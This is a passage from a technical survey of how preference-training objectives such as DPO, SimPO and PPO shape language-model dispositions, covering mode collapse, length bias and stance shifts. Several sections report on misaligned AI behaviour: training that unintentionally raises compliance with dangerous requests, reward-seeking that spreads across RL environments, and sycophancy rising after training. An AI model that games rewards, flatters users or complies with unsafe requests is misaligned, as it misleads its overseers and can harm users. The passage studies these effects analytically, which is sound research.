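| Finding Boolean rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both versions included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, so the penalty did not prevent the narrowing. The correction depends on good estimates of how frequent each answer is. With groups of four answers instead of sixteen, the causal task's figure was only 17.6%. A method that gives extra reward to rare answers would increase variety whatever had reduced it, so these gains are stronger evidence that the correction works than that the proposed cause of the narrowing is right.

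More direct evidence comes from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution the model gave. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods in five domains. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to be different solutions after training. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards, depending on the method.

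No annotator took part in this stage, and every correct solution earned the same reward, so human preferences cannot explain the narrowing. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that such rewards alone do not favour narrowing. It happens because the model learns from its own samples, where a solution that has become rare seldom appears and so is seldom reinforced. Repeatedly training on one stored example of each solution found so far improved both accuracy and variety.

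### Judges who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the problem is present in the preference data before any objective acts on it. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators do the same with text, the reward contains a bonus for typical wording, which Zhang's team models with the base model's own probabilities:

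$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They also include a noise term, omitted here. The weight $\alpha$ measures the annotators' taste for typical text and has nothing to do with the entropy weight in Slocum and colleagues' method. Putting this reward into the exact solution changes the log-odds to

$$\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,A)-r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,B)}{\beta}$$

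The inherited term now has a multiplier greater than one. Training exaggerates whatever the reference model already favoured, even between answers of equal quality.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more helpful answer was also more predictable. Using Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability gave $\alpha = 0.57$, and using GLM 4.5 gave 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

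Taken at face value, these effects are large. If the reference model tells one joke twice as often as an equally good one, $\alpha = 0.57$ raises the ratio to 3 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and to 104 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. But the fit used log-likelihood per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the coefficient must be divided by 200, which lowers the multiplier at $\beta = 0.1$ from 6.7 to about 1.03. The evidence that annotators reward predictable text is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much that preference narrows a model.

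Matching on correctness also leaves other differences between the answers. A well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects quality.

The prompting method the paper is named after asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing it increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times. This shows that much of the variety survives training and appears under a different prompt, which fits any of the explanations. Stating probabilities may not be what increases diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers. With both requests in the system prompt and up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 76.3% of the answers to simple questions and the request with probabilities covered 77.6%.

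The narrowing depends on both the annotators' typicality bias and the objective, because the multiplier contains $\alpha/\beta$. Removing the bias from the labels or raising $\beta$ would reduce the narrowing.

### Losses before preference training, and models that vary too much

Some of the variety disappears before the anchor or the comparisons are used. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from the same base. Think and Instruct went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with different data, while RL-Zero had only reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

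| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think models' SFT examples came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different timing of the losses to the data. The comparison is confounded, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think SFT model and recovered some of the variety that model had lost. Still, SFT uses no preference comparisons, expected return or KL anchor, so none of the explanations above accounts for the largest loss in either line. The log-odds formula does imply that DPO then inherits the SFT model's narrow range of outputs.

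The reinforcement learning results also suggest that collapse isn't inevitable. The Think line had no KL penalty at that stage, and average diversity rose slightly. But diversity fell sharply on tasks where the reward applied directly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line.

A model can also give fewer different answers because it makes fewer mistakes. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

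Repetition can also come from particular training documents, which are a different cause in the data from annotators' taste. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Trained models can also vary too much. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the variety of answers from four instruction-tuned models with that of people. They divided the probability that two of a model's answers match by the probability that two human answers match, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much. For programs, where they used degree of similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models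 had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both above and below.

A model can have a ratio near 1 without giving the right answers in the right proportions. The 70–30 panel from the start of this section has a coincidence probability of 0.58. The model that ended at 96.7% has a ratio of 1.6, which correctly indicates a problem, but the model that ended at 36.8% has a ratio of 0.92 and looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it reverses the majority and the minority.

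### Telling the explanations apart

Part of the disagreement is about which standard to judge the trained model by, and a model can meet one standard while failing another. Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the reward model's preferences, GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely, and Dymetman wants correct answers to keep the relative proportions they had in the base model.

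Answering the causal question requires an experiment on a task with a short list of equally good answers, such as naming a US state, so that the KL-anchored optimum can be computed exactly. The experimenter would label the same pairs twice, once with people's choices and once with coin tosses, then train the same starting model separately on each set of labels, saving checkpoints during training. The explanations predict different results.

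| Measurement | Narrow optimum | Popular answers reinforce themselves | Judges prefer typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model against the computed optimum | They match | The trained model is narrower | They match |
| Longer training at the same β | No change after convergence | Narrower, if the anchor is weak | No change after convergence |
| Different random seeds | The same answer wins | The winner can differ | The same answer wins |
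| Coin-toss labels instead of human ones | Still as narrow as the reference model | Still narrows | Much less narrowing |

A reward model trained on enough coin tosses would score all the states about equally, so the experimenter should include some wrong answers that always lose, such as Canadian provinces, for the third and fourth rows. Without them, popular answers would have no reward advantage for training to reinforce. Measuring the variety of the SFT model's answers before preference training would keep the experimenter from attributing the SFT model's habits to that training.

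Changing $\beta$ alone is the easiest experiment to run, but it would not distinguish between these explanations. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the learned term, strengthens the pull back toward the reference model and reduces $\alpha/\beta$, so all the explanations predict more variety.

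## What else in the loss shapes what is learned?

Two developers can train the same starting model on the same comparisons, with the same link function and the same $\beta$, and still get models that behave differently. One reason is that their losses can compute each answer's score from the model's probabilities in different ways. Another is that the exact solutions in the previous sections assume that the network can represent any set of probabilities and that training runs to convergence, neither of which is true in practice.

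### Adding up tokens or averaging them

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO's implicit reward has one term per token:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose a training step makes explanatory prose slightly more likely, adding 0.01 to the log-probability of every token in two answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 400-token answer gains 0.4 points of implicit reward and a 100-token answer gains 0.1. If the longer answer won, the gap has widened by 0.3, although the model has learned nothing about these answers except that one is longer. If the shorter answer won, lowering the same log-probabilities by 0.01 would widen the gap by the same amount. These effects roughly cancel when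 long and short answers win equally often. When long answers win more often, summing over tokens amplifies the preference for length already in the labels.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is an early study of this problem. It subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward the model should maximise, which adds the term $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside DPO's logistic function. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and the two answers above, the push starts at 0.43 instead of 0.50 if the longer answer wins, and at 0.57 if the shorter one wins. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and changes how the loss computes the likelihood of long answers. The resulting models wrote answers 10–40% shorter and performed better, especially at reasoning, so that part of the extra length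 was an artifact of the objective.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO), introduced in *SimPO* (2024), averages over tokens instead. If $a_\theta(x,y)$ is an answer's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Adding 0.01 to every token's log-probability now raises both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the factor $1/|y|$ also appears in the gradient, so each token in a 400-token answer gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer.

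Averaging also means that predictable padding raises an answer's score. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.0, adding 100 tokens of boilerplate that average −0.2 raises the overall average to −0.6. With $\beta = 2$, the score rises from −2.0 to −1.2. Training on the pair then has little effect if the padded answer is the preferred one, because the model already ranks it well, but pushes hard against the padded answer if it is the rejected one.

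The target margin $\gamma$ requires the winner to lead by more than zero. On a pair where judges split 70 to 30, the ordinary logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. With $\gamma = 1$ it is lowest at 1.43, the gap the ordinary loss would give for an 81 to 19 split. An even split still gives a gap of zero. When the split is uneven, the margin trains the model as if the judges had agreed more than they did, so the model can hold a stance more firmly than its judges did.

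SimPO also drops the reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that it behaves like a method with a uniform reference model. Replacing DPO with SimPO therefore changes the averaging, the margin and the reference model together. If the new model writes shorter answers, an evaluator needs further runs that change one of the three at a time before attributing this to the averaging.

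### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss, like IPO's, depends on the two answers' probabilities only through their ratio. DPO's loss falls whenever that ratio shifts in favor of the preferred answer, even if both answers become less likely. The probability they lose then goes to answers that nobody compared.

For example, the starting model might respond to a user's dangerous request with a polite refusal 45% of the time, a blunt refusal 45% of the time, and compliance 10% of the time. Judges always prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one, but they never see the compliant answer.

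If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, training would raise the polite refusal's score and lower the blunt one's. The polite refusal would become more likely, as the judges wanted. But a neural network shares its weights across answers. At the opposite extreme is a model with a single adjustable weight, $\theta$, on refusal wording:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta f(y)}$$

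Let $f$ be 0 for compliance, 2 for the polite refusal, and 3 for the blunt one, which refuses more emphatically. The ratio of polite to blunt is then $e^{-\theta}$. Training can raise it only by making $\theta$ negative, which penalises both refusals and favours compliance. The table shows the results with $\beta = 1$. In the second and third rows, training stops at the same DPO loss, and in the last row it runs to the minimum of a loss described below.

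| Model | Polite refusal | Blunt refusal | Compliance | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Separate score for each answer | 82% | 11% | 7% | 0.13 |
| One shared weight | 8% | 1% | 91% | 0.13 |
| One shared weight, with an SFT term | 44% | 25% | 31% | 0.45 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, and the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one equally often in both. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the preferred answer's own probability or sample from the model.

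In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement. They found that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply increase the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to preference pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and devised a score to find such pairs. Removing the worst of them largely prevented the drop in refusals.

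Another remedy adds an SFT term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, so that the loss depends directly on the winner's own probability. In the last row of the table, this term has the same weight as the DPO loss. It stops the slide, but the model still complies three times as often as before, because a single weight can't favour politeness without weakening refusals. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a group of "pointwise" losses that raise the winner and lower the loser independently of the gap between them. One of these, Cal-DPO, sets a target for each response's log-probability relative to the reference model, $1/(2\beta)$ for the winner and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the loser, and penalises deviations from it.

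*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes displacement to the limits of a fixed dataset. It summarises a theoretical result that methods such as DPO need comparisons covering the answers of every model that training might produce, while reinforcement learning needs to cover only the best model's answers. In the example, reinforcement learning would start to sample the compliant answer as it became common, and if the reward model scored it low, training would make it less likely again. This works only if the reward model correctly scores an answer that judges never saw.

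The example also complicates the causal test from the first section. Reversing the labels would make $\theta$ positive and reduce compliance, so compliance depends on the labels even though no judge favoured it. A disposition that passes the test was therefore influenced by the labels, but the judges may not have wanted it.

### Where the reward is read

A language model can act as a reward model in two ways. An explicit reward model multiplies the network's internal representation of an answer by a separate set of weights, called a head, to produce a score. An implicit reward model, such as a DPO model, computes the score by comparing the answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. Both can start from the same network and train on the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

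The explicit and implicit models can still generalise differently. Suppose judges prefer the one-word answer "unsure" to "certain", and neither "doubtful" nor "sure" ever appears in training. If the network represents "doubtful" much as it represents "unsure", and "sure" much as it represents "certain", the explicit model will score "doubtful" above "sure". If the implicit model's internal representations are held fixed and training adjusts only the output weights of "unsure" and "certain", the probabilities of "doubtful" and "sure" change only because all probabilities must add up to one. Both therefore change by the same factor, and the implicit model learns no preference between them. In a real network the internal representations change too, so the implicit model can learn some of that preference.

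In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin and colleagues studied this difference and found that implicit reward models rely more on superficial cues in the particular tokens. As a result, these models often generalised worse to answers with different wording, and even to new answers of the same kind as the training data. Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model must be able to write a good answer before it can recognise one. The team challenged this by showing that such a model can learn to check solutions to a problem it can't solve.

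A DPO model and its implicit reward are the same network, so the model may express a stance strongly in the phrases that won comparisons and weakly in different wording. A model trained against an explicit reward might express the stance more evenly across phrasings. If so, an evaluator who tests only the original phrasing would overestimate how general the DPO model's stance is.

### Stopping before the optimum

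A real model can be far from the exact optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, measured how often a trained model gives the winning answer a higher probability than the losing one. On common preference datasets, most of the leading models tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the explanation is that DPO, like IPO, can fit a pair well and still leave the loser more probable if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. When the winner is much longer, the reference model can easily favour the loser by a factor of $e^{30}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training that opens a gap of 2 in implicit reward multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. The loss has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the push from 0.50 to 0.12, so training on this pair has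 almost finished, even though the loser is still about 22,000 times as probable as the winner.

A low ranking accuracy therefore does not show that a model failed to learn from its judges. In this case the implicit reward is clearly higher for the preferred response, but the probabilities reflect length as well as preference. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that under DPO, ranking responses by reward often gives a different order from ranking them by likelihood, and that SimPO's averaged score makes the two orders match by design.

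Early stopping can reverse the predicted effect of $\beta$. The panel described earlier prefers A to B by 70 to 30. With a neutral reference model and a separate adjustable score for each answer, the optimal model gives A 70% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.98% when $\beta = 0.1$. But a smaller $\beta$ also shrinks DPO's gradient. After 400 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the model with $\beta = 1$ gives A 67% of the time, and the model with $\beta = 0.1$ only 54%. The second model would need 40,000 steps to cover the same share of the distance to its own optimum as the first, measured by the implicit-reward gap. Developers usually train with optimisers that rescale the gradient, which removes much of this difference in speed. Even so, an evaluator who knows $\beta$ but not the learning rate and the number of steps cannot tell how far a model should have moved.

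Raheja and Pochhi point out that in DPO, the link between $\beta$ and the KL penalty holds only at the optimum, and the loss doesn't enforce the penalty during training. PPO-style training subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. Two models with the same objective on paper can therefore differ because one method stopped far from their shared optimum.

### When the model cannot express the reward

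Longer training doesn't always close the gap. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan et al., 2025) showed that DPO in effect estimates a reward function from a restricted set, the rewards that the language model can express through its own probabilities. If the true reward lies outside this set, DPO finds the nearest one inside it, even when people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The result can reverse a preference, lower the average reward or change sharply with the choice of comparison pairs.

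The model with one weight on refusal wording can illustrate all of this. In this example, the polite refusal has a true reward of 1, the blunt refusal 0 and compliance −5, and judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This time judges also compare the refusals with compliance, which loses more than 99% of those comparisons. The next table shows each method's optimum with unlimited data and $\beta = 1$. The reinforcement learning rows use a separate reward model that has learned the true rewards.

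| Training | Polite refusal | Blunt refusal | Compliance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | −0.05 |
| DPO, one weight, 90% of pairs compare the two refusals | 47% | 37% | 16% | −0.34 |
| DPO, one weight, three pairs equally common | 29% | 70% | 1% | 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning, one weight | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Either method, separate score for each answer | 73% | 27% | 0.04% | 0.73 |

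When most pairs compare the two refusals, DPO makes the model comply more often and lowers the average reward. Reinforcement learning moves the same weight in the opposite direction, because its objective depends on how likely the model is to give each answer and how good that answer is. DPO instead rewards predicting comparisons correctly, and most of those comparisons are between the two refusals. When the pairs are equally common, DPO also reduces compliance, but it leaves the blunt refusal far more likely than the polite one that judges prefer. In the last row, the methods agree because the model can express any reward.

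An example with one weight exaggerates the problem, since a large language model has billions. But large models still share those weights across a vast number of possible answers, and developers often adjust only a small part of the network. Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss. These let the loss fit rewards that the language model can't represent, and move the result toward what reinforcement learning would produce.

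DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum in theory, but the models they produce can still differ because of the restricted set of rewards, the reward model's errors or incomplete training. Repeating both runs with more adjustable weights would help an evaluator separate these causes, since a difference due to limited capacity should shrink.

### Strategies that work everywhere

Reinforcement learning scores whole attempts at a task, and what a model learns also depends on how training distributes updates across tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, with the same total computation, training on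 more varied environments, each a task with its own way of awarding reward, favours strategies that work across them, such as seeking reward.

If the number of training updates is fixed, adding environments reduces practice for a trick that works in only one environment far more than for a general strategy. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates, divided equally among $N$ environments. The trick gets practice from only $10{,}000/N$ of them, while the general strategy also benefits from updates in other environments. If each of those is worth a fraction $\tau$ of an update in the trick's environment, the general strategy gets $1 + (N-1)\tau$ times as much practice as the trick. With $\tau = 0.1$ and 10 environments, the general strategy gets the equivalent of 1,900 updates and the trick gets 1,000. With 1,000 environments, the general strategy gets about 1,009 and the trick gets 10.

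An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, works out a similar competition in a toy model. It writes the average reward in an environment as

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model reasons about how to obtain reward, $s$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ is its average reward when it relies on local habits. Reward-seeking spreads while $s$ exceeds $\ell$. Both skills improve with practice and can eventually reach the same level, so the outcome depends on whether reward-seeking takes over before local habits catch up. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win. The relation is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

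This result holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by habit never helps a model that reasons about reward. Training also runs until learning levels off, so the result does not test the prediction about a fixed amount of computation. Finally, a general strategy is not necessarily suspect, since, as one reader of the post observed, arithmetic probably generalises well too.

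The starting model matters here, as it did for the KL anchor. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which traits that are already common gain the most from further training. Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of growing reward-seeking in one training run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3.

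If a general strategy emerges this way, removing environments one at a time may never reveal its source, because each contributes only a little. A better experiment would vary the number of environments while keeping the starting model and the total number of updates fixed. It should also use several randomly chosen sets of each smaller size, so that the result does not depend on which environments remain.

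## What changes when the same comparisons are used with a different objective?

In a cross-objective comparison, researchers train copies of the same starting model on the same set of comparisons and change only the objective. If the copies end up with different dispositions, the comparisons alone cannot explain the difference. Bhatia and colleagues did this for political and moral stances, using PPO, DPO and SimPO.

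The study measures stances with 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote. Each model answers every question five times. A shift of 0.10 in support means the average probability of support rose by ten percentage points. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reclassified 25,000 answers, its labels matched those of GPT-4o, the usual classifier, 93% of the time.

### Where the models started

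The team first ran SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive.

The models picked up these leanings quickly. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutrality by 0.38, and the model was close to its most neutral point after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's neutrality by 0.01 and its support by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody chose these stances.

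In a sample of 500 "neutral" WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A model that becomes more neutral may therefore have learned to refuse rather than give balanced answers.

### Ordinary comparisons

The team then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from each of two common datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback (whose labels come from AI ratings). They conclude that preference training on such data causes "minimal to no value drift", but the changes they report for UltraFeedback are harder to describe that way. Each cell below gives the change in support, followed by the change in opposition.

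| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is almost twice the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised Llama's support for immigration. Bhatia and colleagues cite the smaller shift as evidence that SFT shapes values. The direction of the shift also depends on the method. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO mostly replaced neutral answers with supportive ones, while DPO mostly replaced them with opposing ones. With 50 questions per topic, a shift of a few hundredths could be noise, but the gap of 0.26 between SimPO and DPO is too large to dismiss that way.

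The team attributes the small shifts to a small "value gap", meaning that the winning and losing answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. But a model can learn a disposition that its training pairs don't contain. Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy rise sharply after training on pairs with no examples of it.

A study of Olmo 3 also suggests that ordinary preference data can change a model's values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, reports that the largest changes came in those two stages. The researchers could predict the changes during DPO from the preference data without training a model, with a rank correlation of 0.74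 between predicted and actual changes. The value gap in a dataset may therefore be larger than classifying the stance of each answer would suggest.

### Pairs written to disagree

To create a large value gap, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a value and one opposing it. In one condition they always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they used the same texts with every label reversed.

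When the labels favoured support for immigration, the Llama model that started from WildChat shifted toward that stance by 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO and 0.00 under PPO. The next table gives the shift toward whichever stance the labels favoured, averaged over all 11 topics.

| Starting model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
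| Llama 3B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| After Alpaca | Opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The last two rows may be unreliable because the paper reports identical shifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca. One model's figures were probably copied from the other's by mistake.

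Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already holds, but moves the model only partway toward a stance it does not hold. Their main example is immigration with reversed labels, where they report a figure of 0.46 as support in the text. The appendix table shows that opposition rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06. The rise in opposition is close to the 0.53 rise in support under the original labels.

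On other topics, the reversal was far more than partial. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so DPO multiplied its odds by more than 300. Averaged over the topics, the Llama model moved slightly further with reversed labels than with the original labels. The team's description fits Qwen better, since its shift toward opposition was about half its shift toward support.

The log-odds account of the KL anchor can explain such an asymmetry, since the same increase in log-odds adds less probability to a stance that the model rarely took before. Bhatia and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already finds the winning answer likely. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, however, so the logistic factor that scales the gradient is 0.50 for every pair, regardless of how likely the winning answer is.

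The measurement can be fragile, as the results for racism show. DPO lowered the Llama model's measured support for racism by 0.07 when the labels favoured answers supporting it, and raised measured support by 0.18 when the labels favoured answers opposing it. The classifier received only the word "racism" as its topic, so it may have counted an answer that takes racism seriously as support.

### A habit that both sets of labels taught

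Reversing the labels changed which side the Llama model took after DPO, but the model learned to take sides either way. Its neutrality fell by an average of 0.40 with supportive labels and 0.43 with opposing ones.

Reversing the labels is therefore a poor test of why a model became opinionated. Both answers in each pair were written under instructions to express a view, so no pair compared an opinion with a neutral reply. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and what happens to the probability of other answers depends on the network. Here, most of the probability that the favoured stance gained came from neutral answers.

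The objective also affected neutrality. With opposing labels, SimPO raised the same model's average neutrality by 0.05. Someone might blame the texts for the loss of neutrality after testing only DPO, or the objective after comparing only DPO with SimPO. Adding neutral answers to the pairs would show how much the texts contributed.

### Three objectives, two learning rates

Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 20 times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ they used for SimPO and PPO. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so this difference may partly explain why DPO appeared to change values strongly, while SimPO appeared to change them modestly and PPO to preserve them.

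All three methods ran for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 890 steps on the synthetic pairs. With common optimisers such as Adam, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, even when the losses have very different gradient sizes. DPO could therefore change the model's weights much more in the same number of steps. The objective, as defined here, includes the loss and its settings but not the learning rate, so these results don't establish that the differences are artifacts of the objective.

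The learning rate cannot explain all the differences between the methods. On UltraFeedback, DPO moved support less than SimPO did, and it was the only method to raise opposition by at least 0.10 on any of the three topics. A higher learning rate would explain a larger shift more easily than a shift in a different direction.

UltraFeedback also has more than six times as many pairs as the synthetic set, so three epochs on it give the slower methods many more training steps. This may be why PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 with UltraFeedback but by only 0.05 with the synthetic pairs, if both results come from the Llama model after WildChat, as the paper's discussion implies. A small value gap in ordinary data cannot explain that difference, since PPO had the larger effect with the data that had the smaller gap.

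### Why PPO and SimPO held still

The team attributes PPO's small shifts to its KL penalty. In their sweep, a larger penalty kept the model's stances closer to where they started, as the standard formula predicts. But the main experiments used $\beta = 0.05$, a weak penalty. At the exact optimum, a half-point reward advantage over another answer would multiply an answer's relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

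PPO changed the model's stance substantially after Alpaca, where reversed labels raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 under DPO. If both PPO runs used the same penalty, the penalty alone does not explain why PPO changed the model's stance so little after WildChat.

PPO can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. A model that has learned neutrality from WildChat will rarely produce an opinionated answer, so the reward model will rarely score one. The reward model also trained on pairs in which both answers took sides, so its score for a neutral answer depends on how it generalises. A model trained on Alpaca expresses opinions more readily, so PPO has more opinionated answers to reinforce. Counting the stances that PPO sampled during training would test this explanation.

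The SimPO paper argues that the training signal fades once the winning answer leads by the target margin $\gamma$. That would be true of a hinge loss, but SimPO uses a logistic loss, whose signal fades gradually. With the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the signal's strength is 0.62 when the two answers score equally and still 0.50 when the winner reaches the margin.

The team's sweep over the margin $\gamma$ is also evidence against this explanation, because changing $\gamma$ left the size and timing of the shifts largely unchanged. If SimPO had stopped because it reached the margin, a larger margin should have produced larger shifts. A low learning rate would produce small shifts at any of these margins.

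### The sweep that runs backwards

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ keeps a DPO model closer to the reference model and a larger one allows bigger shifts. They report that their sweep confirms this. The standard formula implies the opposite, and they found the opposite for PPO.

In the synthetic data, the favoured side wins every comparison, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the implicit-reward gap widens. A given gap corresponds to a much larger change in the odds when $\beta$ is small, so with enough training a smaller $\beta$ should allow a larger shift.

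The sweep could still be accurate if training stopped early enough to reverse the usual effect of $\beta$, although common optimisers make this less likely. Running the sweep for several times as many steps would help test this, because the order should change if early stopping was the cause.

In the meantime, an evaluator should not use this sweep to decide whether a strong disposition came from a weak anchor.

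### What remains after equal tuning

To address the problem of unequal settings, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses that train on fixed pairs, giving each the same preceding SFT stage and its own search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The highest learning rate in that search was $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO.

Two of the eight, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. Both score an answer by its odds, the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. The team moved SFT into a separate stage and multiplied the logarithm of these odds by $\beta$.

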